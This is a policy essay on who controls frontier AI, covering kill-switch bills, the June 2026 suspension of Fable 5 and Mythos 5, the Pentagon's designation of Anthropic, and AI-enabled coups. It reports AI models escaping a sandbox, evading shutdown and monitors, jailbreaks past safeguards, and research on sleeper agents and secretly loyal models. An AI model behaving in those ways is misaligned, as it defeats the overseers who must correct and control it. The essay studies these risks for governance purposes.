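The Stimson Center argued on 29 June that restricting access concentrates control over AI in a few companies and agencies, and draws money and attention away from making systems harder to attack. It recommended faster patching, support for open models and more investment in resilience. It conceded that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

Events since then support the point about control. A private company and a few officials decided who could use the model, left many of the users unnamed, and then produced a framework that most of the industry couldn't read. There is no public evidence that anyone chose partners to reward allies or punish critics, though the secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect.

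The claim that restricting access to AI takes resources away from resilience has less support. The Stimson Center notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's 2027 budget. That would weaken defence, but it doesn't show that restrictions on AI used up the money or caused the cut. Executive Order 14409 directed agencies to coordinate the repair of software flaws and to make defensive tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Glasswing also restricts access mainly to help get software flaws repaired.

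Anthropic defends the restriction by arguing that a temporary lead lets the makers of critical software fix it first. The company said in May that no one, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that many other developers would soon have similar models. Firefox is the clearest public example of the lead working as intended. Nobody has measured how many attacks the restriction prevented, and the open-source figures show that a few months is far too short for many projects to fix their software.

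Releasing Mythos to everyone in April would not have solved that problem. Maintainers who were already asking for fewer reports would have received more, and attackers could have used the model to search the same code. Wider access does help organisations that can repair their own software, which is a reason to verify many defenders, as OpenAI does. Volunteer projects mostly need people to check and write fixes, and paying them would make better use of a head start that lasts only months.

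## Powers to shut a model down

Unlike a developer's limits on who receives a model, a shutdown takes the model away from people who already have it, including people who have done nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a US government order led the company to switch off both models for every customer. Members of Congress have since proposed laws that would regulate such shutdowns or make companies prepare for them.

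In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Kevin Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) argue that lawmakers who want "kill switches" have left it dangerously unclear who activates the switch, what it shuts off and when that is justified. The proposals differ on all three points.

### The American proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from responding, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down completely. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, and one that lacked the required controls could face fines of up to $2 million a day. The secretary would update the definitions of covered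 companies and systems every year.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another US House of Representatives bill, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the model's development, its internal use by the developer, and its release. It could also be partial, for example by barring certain users or requiring a specific safeguard. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

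Under Anthropic's own draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
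| When | After an incident | Before or during a catastrophe | When a catastrophe is imminent |
| Harm required | None for most triggers; at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage for one | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as the FRONTIER Act |
| Models covered | Over $100 million of compute, from firms earning at least $500 million a year from them | Over 10^26 operations in training | Frontier models |
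| Court's role | Review after the order | Review of final orders | Approval before the order |

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to shut a model down with the companies. Anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, and the developer would be responsible for using it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A developer knows its model best and can act without waiting for an official, but it loses money whenever it switches the model off.

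None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was introduced and sent to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by September. Kennedy tried to fast-track the Emergency Button Act on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. Paul instead proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Anthropic's draft was still circulating among lawmakers in October. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted another bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

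### Misuse and loss of control

Most debate over kill switches is about AI systems that stop obeying people. A shutdown power designed for that case may be of little use against a person who misuses an obedient system.

The Kill Switch Act has four triggers. Officials could act if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its abilities or actions from a monitor, pursued a goal its developer or operator hadn't intended, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The first three concern loss of control. The fourth could also cover misuse, because a developer doesn't intend its model to help a criminal who has jailbroken it. But the fourth applies only after the harm has occurred, so an order could prevent only further attacks.

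Only the fourth trigger in the bill requires any harm, so a model that changed one of its safety restrictions without permission would meet the definition even if nothing bad followed. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) nevertheless presents the bill as a response to systems that can cause catastrophic harm, and The Next Web describes its bar for intervention as high, at least on paper. The order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a full shutdown for a trivial fault, but the secretary would judge what is proportionate.

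The bill exempts incidents during structured testing, but its wording doesn't settle whether the exemption still applies once a model escapes the test environment. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that sponsors introduced the bill days after a frontier model hacked another AI company. The Next Web reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a research sandbox during an internal test. OpenAI could argue that the whole incident was part of a test, while officials could reply that testing ended when the models left the sandbox. The bill's text is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may explain the ambiguity.

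The FRONTIER Act deals with misuse more directly, and the secretary could act under it before anyone was hurt. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It also covers a model that evades human control, and one that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The last case could involve both misuse and loss of control, since a criminal might start an AI agent and leave it unsupervised.

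Anthropic's draft uses the same thresholds but covers fewer dangers. According to CNA, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The first two are mainly forms of misuse. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although a chemical attack aided by a model could also kill more than 50 people.

### How long a company waits for a judge

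Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order. The secretary then has five days to answer, and a request left unanswered counts as refused. The order stays in force meanwhile. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a model could stay off until the secretary lifted the order or a court intervened.

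The FRONTIER Act sets firm time limits on orders but restricts court review at first. The commerce secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, without a full technical assessment. The order can come without warning to the company if the danger is too imminent to allow it. The company can demand a hearing within the Commerce Department, where the secretary has to justify the order, but no court can review it unless the company argues that the law is unconstitutional. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it on a fresh finding, and the company can challenge it in court.

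A company could therefore lose its main product for 45 days without a judge considering the evidence. The secretary couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts, which prevents officials from avoiding the courts indefinitely. Going 45 days without review may be tolerable during a fast-moving attack, but it could be long enough for a commercial service to lose customers permanently.

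The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that under Anthropic's draft the government could block a model only with a judge's approval. This would protect the company much better but make blocking a model somewhat slower. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its own models hard to shut down, and it recently faced an order that no judge had approved in advance.

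### What a switch can reach

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop it from answering requests, but not with a single switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), powerful systems run across many machines, so switching off individual servers may not stop them. A developer needs software that can cut off all access to the model, including access through cloud companies.

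A developer can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The Kill Switch Act therefore covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service, a programming interface or a similar mechanism. A company that only published weights would probably fall outside it. So would a small hosting firm that ran someone else's open model, because it wouldn't earn $500 million a year from the model.

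The FRONTIER Act goes further because it counts letting others copy a model as deployment, so Commerce could stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights. An order would also apply to altered versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. It would not bind someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded the weights, and that person would be hard to stop anyway if they were in another country.

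This difference gives misusers a reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off. In the earlier example, where B is the value of success, an attack was worth 0.5B − 30 with the hosted frontier model and 0.3B − 20 with the open-weight one. If a shutdown has a chance q of interrupting the attack with the hosted model, that attack is worth

0.5(1 − q)B − 30

When q is 0.2, people with B below about 67 quit, those between 67 and 100 switch to the open model, and the rest stay with the hosted model. When q reaches 0.4, the hosted model succeeds no more often than the open one and costs more to use, so everyone who still attacks uses the open model. If the open model improves to a 0.4 chance of success at a cost of 24, this happens at a q of only 0.2.

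A rare shutdown won't produce anything like those values, so the prospect of one deters almost nobody. Suppose officials shut a model down once a year, at an unpredictable time, and an attack requires three days of access. The chance of interruption is then less than 1%. Of the 1,000 would-be attackers in the example, about five would quit and nobody would switch. Officials could still shut down the whole model to stop an attack they know about.

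Suspending a single account works much better against misuse because it targets the attacker. If monitoring caught 30% of attackers in time, q would be 0.3. About 67 of the 1,000 would quit and 933 would switch, cutting successful attacks from 500 to 280. Other customers would keep their service unless the monitoring mistook them for attackers.

The Kill Switch Act requires companies to be able to make such suspensions. This may be its most useful provision against misuse, but it also brings officials closer to individual users than any other provision. Either the company or the secretary could identify an account, user or pattern of use as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. Emergency orders are the only ones the bill clearly requires a company to obey, but a company might find it hard to ignore a user named by its regulator.

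### Cutting off the electricity

If nobody can stop an AI system's software, officials might try to cut its power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report Brown University published in October, concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could cut its electricity quickly and lawfully.

Colgan and colleagues set out six responses in order of increasing severity. A company first monitors the system, then disconnects it from networks and cancels its credentials, then shuts down the model. If those steps fail, the data centre's operator can switch off the building. Officials can then try to force network companies to disconnect the data centre, and finally cut it off from the electricity grid.

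Cutting grid power to a data centre may not shut it down. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Officials would also have to find the data centre running the model, and the sites that can run a model are more numerous and less visible than those that can train one. Colgan and colleagues think that a court order is the realistic option if companies refuse to act, and that cutting grid power is a weak fallback at best.

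Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed copy of a closed model and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The original developer has no control over the adapted system, which gives the firm false logs. The Kill Switch Act would probably not cover this firm, because its revenue would be too low. A FRONTIER Act order could cover the adapted model, but officials might have to show that the firm was acting with the developer. Colgan and colleagues say current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

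Colgan and colleagues study loss of control and set misuse aside because a misused system has an owner whom officials can order to act. An order works when the owner is a company whose customer broke the rules, but it is unlikely to help when the owner is the criminal. Police then have to find and seize the equipment. A small group running an open model on its own computers would be hard to find for the same reason that Colgan and colleagues give for rogue systems.

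### The switch as a target

A mandatory switch could also help an attacker. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), fifteen computer scientists and security experts made a similar argument about proposals to give police access to encrypted messages. They warned that police access makes a system more complicated, and that complicated systems have more flaws. Police access also creates a valuable target, since anyone who steals the means of access can read whatever the police can.

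Later events in the United States supported them. A 1994 law requires telephone companies there to be able to carry out wiretaps. In 2024, US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several of these companies. The hackers stole some information that police had requested under court orders, and reportedly reached the systems that handled the wiretaps.

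Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have no direct access to a developer's servers, and the company would carry out each order itself, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. This offers some protection, because breaking into the department's network wouldn't be enough to turn off a model. But attackers could still target the developers, as Salt Typhoon did with the telephone companies, which ran their own wiretap equipment.

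The comparison is weaker on what an intruder gains. An intruder in a wiretap system can quietly collect secrets for months, while one who controls a shutdown switch can interrupt a service, which users notice within minutes and the company can usually reverse. An interruption could still be serious if hospitals or power companies depended on the model. The bill would have Homeland Security consider this danger and the possibility of moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

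AI companies can already turn off the models they host, so legally requiring this ability adds less risk than a new wiretap system would. Additional features, such as tools for suspending selected users and channels for receiving government orders, are more dangerous. An attacker might be able to use a forged order as effectively as a stolen password. The bill also requires companies to preserve operational data after an emergency order. If that data includes what users typed, it would be a target much like the wiretap systems. Operating licences built into chips would be riskier still, because many companies' models would depend on them.

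### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had no special shutdown law in June 2026, so it used export controls. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

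This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm points out that the restrictions could also apply when a company's foreign employee used an internal tool that sent requests to the model. This made it very difficult to follow an order based on nationality without cutting off Americans too.

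The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified a number of software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement, on the day of the order, mentioned only a small number of minor, already known flaws. The later account's mention of exploit code makes the government's concern easier to understand.

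Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

If those results are right, Amazon's report did not reveal a danger specific to Fable, because anyone could get the same output from another company or from a model that no government could switch off. The tests do not show how much more a determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Anthropic, which badly wanted to restore its product, says the technique exposed none of Mythos's distinctive cyber abilities. It also says that researchers from the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily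 strong.

The administration cited national security. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Bove also cites a Politico report that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

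A government can have good reason to suspend a model before it is sure of the danger. Suppose an outage costs users $20 million a day and a serious bypass would cause $500 million of harm a day. A shutdown that prevented all of that harm would be worthwhile if officials put the chance that the bypass was serious above 4%. A worrying report three days after the release of a new model that could write exploits might well have met that threshold. But evidence that eight other models could produce the same output should have sharply lowered the estimate, and each further day of suspension then needed a better justification.

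The order also fitted the stated danger poorly. American criminals could use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones, and most foreign users had no interest in hacking. The order probably covered foreigners because it relied on export controls, which apply to them. Anthropic shut off access for everyone, which matched the security concern better than the order did but was much more disruptive.

### The terms of restoration

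On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. CyberScoop describes this as an agreement reached after weeks of negotiation with the White House and the Commerce Department. According to Bove, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

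As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how much more often, so it is impossible to say whether the filter's protection justifies the extra blocked requests.

As with the classifiers used to detect large training runs, false alarms could far outnumber correct ones. If one coding request in 10,000 used the technique, a filter that caught 99% of such requests and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would block about 100 harmless requests for every genuine attempt.

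A blocked request then goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had reproduced the disputed output, so the filter does very little to prevent the output that led to the suspension. It may still stop someone from developing the technique into something more dangerous, which would justify some inconvenience.

Anthropic also committed to giving the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, reporting significant jailbreaks quickly, and sharing its threat reports before publishing them. It would assign staff to shared government priorities and provide computing power for official tests. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so the suspension did not prompt all of it. But none of the commitments was necessary to fix the problem that Amazon had found.

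Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A scale like this would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June, though officials may hesitate to rely on one written by the companies it applies to.

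### Effects on misusers and lawful users

The suspension probably deterred few misusers, if any. They had plenty of substitutes for the kind of help described in Amazon's report, and those who wanted more had to wait 18 days. If a worse bypass had existed, the suspension would have allowed time to close it. That benefit is hard to measure, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the suspension stopped an attack.

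The threat of a similar order could also create a new kind of misuse. Anthropic said that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases, because no company can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak. If one such jailbreak is enough to take a model away from hundreds of millions of people, a hostile state could disrupt American businesses just by finding one and making sure officials hear about it. A higher threshold for shutting down a model would make this much harder.

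Lawful users bore most of the burden. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies could lose service without notice if their software automatically used Anthropic's newest model. It advised them to find every system that depended on Fable, check which foreign employees could access it, and review their legal and contractual obligations before switching models. Many users could move to Opus 4.8, so the disruption to routine work was probably moderate. Anthropic offered no equal substitute for tasks that only Fable could do well.

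European customers lost access on the same evening as American ones, although the dispute was between an American company and its government. European customers now have a reason to keep a downloaded model as a fallback, and the best downloadable models are Chinese. If many of them do, American officials will have less influence over how AI is used abroad, and American companies will be able to detect less of the misuse.

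That is a prediction, and the available usage data cannot confirm it. Chinese open models held most of the top places in OpenRouter's August ranking, after the suspension, but the ranking doesn't show why. A proper test would compare Fable's customers with similar customers of a company whose models stayed online, before and after 12 June. If Fable's customers increased their use of open models more than the other group did, the shutdown would be a likely cause.

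### The power to bargain

The June order gave the government leverage in its negotiations with Anthropic, which was losing business every day and preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove observes that the risk of another shutdown could threaten those plans. A government with that leverage can ask for things that have little to do with the original danger. The public record doesn't show that officials did so, but they had the opportunity, and the negotiations were private.

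In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic supported giving the government authority to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Each of the proposals in Congress would have changed what officials could do in June.

The Kill Switch Act would not have authorised the shutdown, because a narrow jailbreak that harmed nobody isn't one of its triggers. But it doesn't forbid other powers, so the government could still have used export controls.

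Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have had to make at least a preliminary determination that Fable presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic could have argued that the model's help was already available elsewhere. But the bill's explicit exception for public information covers only sources "other than a foundation model", so proof that Kimi K2.7 gives the same answer might not have been enough. The whole suspension would also have fallen within the 45 days when ordinary court review is unavailable.

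Anthropic's draft would have required Commerce to persuade a judge that more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, were imminent. Commerce would probably have failed to do so on the evidence now public. The government may have had more evidence than it disclosed, in which case it could have shown the judge that evidence.

The FRONTIER Act would also limit officials' ability to use other laws instead. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the emergency orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's text applies this limit even to the president, and a developer could sue to stop an action that violated it. Anthropic's draft likewise bars other agencies from suspending models, according to CNA. An administration might still give a different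 reason for acting, such as keeping advanced technology from foreigners, which is close to what happened in June. Courts would then have to decide what the real reason was.

Neither bill makes a shutdown depend on whether the government uses the model responsibly. The Kill Switch Act is about models that defy their developers or operators, and the FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Helping an agency lawfully monitor critics would therefore not be grounds for an emergency order against a model.

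One rule in the FRONTIER Act would weaken the government's bargaining position. Every emergency order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. Had this rule applied in June, Anthropic could have fixed the bypass and demanded its models back, and officials would have had to seek the early access, staff and computing power separately.

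## How those who hold the controls could misuse them

Four months before the order against Fable 5, the US government used a different security power against Anthropic. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. Critics saw this as officials using a safety power against a company that had disagreed with them. Control over AI can lead to harm in other ways. Company leaders or insiders may use abilities that nobody else has, thieves and spies may gain more from a single breach, and people in control may use AI to stay in control.

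### Officials and their critics

Officials can use a security power to punish a critic if the law is broad enough to cover what the critic did, no court can stop them in time, and the critic has something to lose. Anthropic, for example, had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and many of its customers worked for the military.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for the Pentagon's use had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated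 AI.

The Pentagon objected that the two categories were nebulous, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the military. On 24 February 2026 he gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

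Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal determination came on 3 March, supported by a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond the law, sought a role in approving operations and became more hostile in the press.

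The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August District Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. Lin found that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal determination, Michael had told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that a law aimed at sabotage by an adversary did not apply to the company.

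On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, since the Pentagon had never retaliated during Anthropic's years of public advocacy.

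Both courts had evidence for their view of the motive. Hegseth's ultimatum concerned a contract term, which supports the appeals court. But a buyer who dislikes a contract can stop buying, and Trump and Hegseth went much further. Their announcements attacked Anthropic's politics and tried to cut the company off from customers whose work was unrelated to the military. The appeals court had to decide only on the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

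The appeals ruling also affects efforts to prevent misuse, because developers rely heavily on training their models to refuse dangerous requests. If that training counts as manipulation, the government can use a safeguard as grounds for excluding the company that built it. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Pentagon must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would suffice. But this requirement may be easy to meet, since the majority accepted the Pentagon's preference for a clean break over reviewing each use of Claude.

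Using two laws meant that the government had to win only once, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out. A company with an even chance in each of two independent cases has a one-in-four chance of winning both. After the California ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

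Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

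Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company was nevertheless reportedly valued at more than $900 billion by September. A start-up that depended on military customers might have given in before any judge ruled.

The Pentagon had a serious argument about private power. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, and a military can't base its plans on a supplier that may refuse a lawful task. But Anthropic was also resisting the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which officeholders could abuse. Each side was trying to limit what the other could do with Claude, and a rule that let either side decide alone would remove a check on that side.

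### AI-enabled coups

People inside an AI company can exploit its strongest model if it gives them a real advantage over everyone else and they can use it without colleagues noticing or objecting. The advantage also has to last long enough for them to turn it into money or power.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the most extreme version of this misuse, in which a small group uses AI to seize a state. A coup today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, so it fails if enough of them refuse. The paper describes how sufficiently advanced AI could remove that obstacle.

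A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and civil servants with an AI workforce loyal to one person. No one would then be left to refuse an illegal order. This requires AI and robots that can do most of the work of an army or ministry, and institutions willing to hand that work over. It also requires systems that obey the leader even when an order is illegal.

The leaders of an AI company could begin a coup by training a model to be secretly loyal to them while appearing to obey its customers. If that model then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. An army might later deploy systems that had passed every security test but would act against it at a chosen moment. The plotters would need enough control over training to hide what they had done, and governments would have to buy widely from a single developer.

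Plotters with exclusive access to an AI model would use its abilities in hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design, which others lacked, to gain influence until they could take power. They would not have to hide anything in the model. Their success would depend on how large their lead was and how long it lasted.

Measures against misuse, such as chip controls, curbs on distillation and limited releases, can lengthen that lead by keeping others behind the frontier. They give defenders the adaptation buffer that Toner wants, but they also prolong the time when a few people control the strongest model. A lead of a few months over open models is probably too short for them to overthrow a government, but it is long enough to spy on a competitor or a regulator.

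Experiments support part of the argument about secret loyalties. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, had four teams look for a goal deliberately trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

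An army that buys a model as an ordinary customer would be in the same position as the fourth team. Neither experiment involved loyalty to a particular person or gave a developer years to perfect the concealment, so a real case could be harder to detect. The experiments show that hidden behaviour can survive testing, but not that anyone could use it to carry out a coup.

A reader's comment on the online version of Davidson and colleagues' work argues that people who use AI to seize power must trust it, because they can't easily use other humans to keep it under control at the same time. If the AI has goals of its own, it could take power for itself, so a coup that put its human leader in charge would be evidence that the AI was doing what its user wanted. The risk of an AI takeover makes a successful coup by humans less likely, but it doesn't make everyone else much safer, because a failed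 attempt could leave the AI in control.

No country yet has an AI workforce that could replace its army, so the loyal-workforce route is the most distant. Smaller abuses would need weak internal monitoring, but not a coup or even a model far ahead of its competitors. For example, an executive could use an unreleased model to find embarrassing information about a politician, or an engineer could use it to steal from another firm.

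### Who could stop Anthropic's leaders

If an AI company's executives abused their position, someone would need the authority to remove them. Anthropic's 26 October 2026 filing to go public sets out who has that authority. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company will have five classes of stock, only one of which is for sale.

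| Holder | Votes on general shareholder matters | Power over the board |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders | 49.9% together | Vote on a minority of directors, but the founders can outvote them |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1%, through a single share | Elect the minority of directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally none | Elects and removes the majority of directors |

A majority of the founders decides how to vote their share, so any four of them can outvote every public investor, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly but can replace a majority of the directors, who could then do so.

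Anthropic says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Its filing warns investors that the company's decisions may conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors who wanted quicker profits could not force the company to release a model it considered dangerous, but investors also could not remove leaders who misused one.

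The trust is therefore the main internal check on the founders. It is stronger than the checks at many companies where a founder holds most of the votes, because it can change the board without the founders' consent. But the trustees could act on an abuse only if they learned of it, and the people best able to tell them work for the executives. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic will use an exemption from stock-market rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles director nominations and governance. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

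Nothing public suggests that the founders or trustees have abused their powers. Their votes don't give them direct use of a model. An executive who misused Claude would need passwords and cooperative staff rather than shareholder approval. The ownership structure matters after the misuse, when someone has to decide whether to investigate and whom to dismiss.

### Bigger prizes for thieves and spies

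Concentration makes a theft worse if it brings together valuable things that were previously apart and the thief can use them before anyone replaces them or cuts off access. Stolen model weights remain useful indefinitely because the company cannot disable them, as it can a stolen password once it notices the theft.

Suppose ten developers each have a different model and a 2% chance a year of a theft that does 50 units of harm. Their combined expected loss is 10 units a year. If a government agency then collects copies of all ten models and has a 2% chance a year of a theft that takes them all and does 500 units of harm, it adds another 10 units to the expected loss. The collection would also attract better spies, and if they raised the agency's chance of a breach to 5%, the agency would add 25 units instead of 10.

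Limiting who may store a model can reduce theft. If ten companies store the same weights and each has an independent 2% chance per year of having them stolen, the annual chance of at least one theft is about 18%, compared with 2% for one company. But a central store of many companies' models, chip-signing keys or users' records makes each theft more harmful. The American licensing bill, which lets officials request weights, could create such a store.

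A spy may also prefer to leave the controls in place and influence them secretly. Someone with access to a list of approved users could add an accomplice, and someone inside a monitoring system could learn what defenders have noticed. This might do more harm than outright theft because the controller would keep trusting the system.

### Using AI to stay in control

A government or company could also use AI to prevent anyone from challenging its control. It would need to monitor potential challengers and stop them from getting comparable AI. It would also need people or AI systems that would carry out its orders.

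The policy writer Anton Leicht suggests in *Locked Down* that a government could meet these conditions. A state that controls chips and software can use its best AI to watch for competing projects, monitor how people use chips and extend its own lead, whereas states couldn't use printing presses to stop other people from printing. Leicht concedes that governments have sometimes failed to contain a technology, such as encryption in the 1990s, but he thinks AI is easier to control because it depends on large data centres and on companies that need the government's goodwill.

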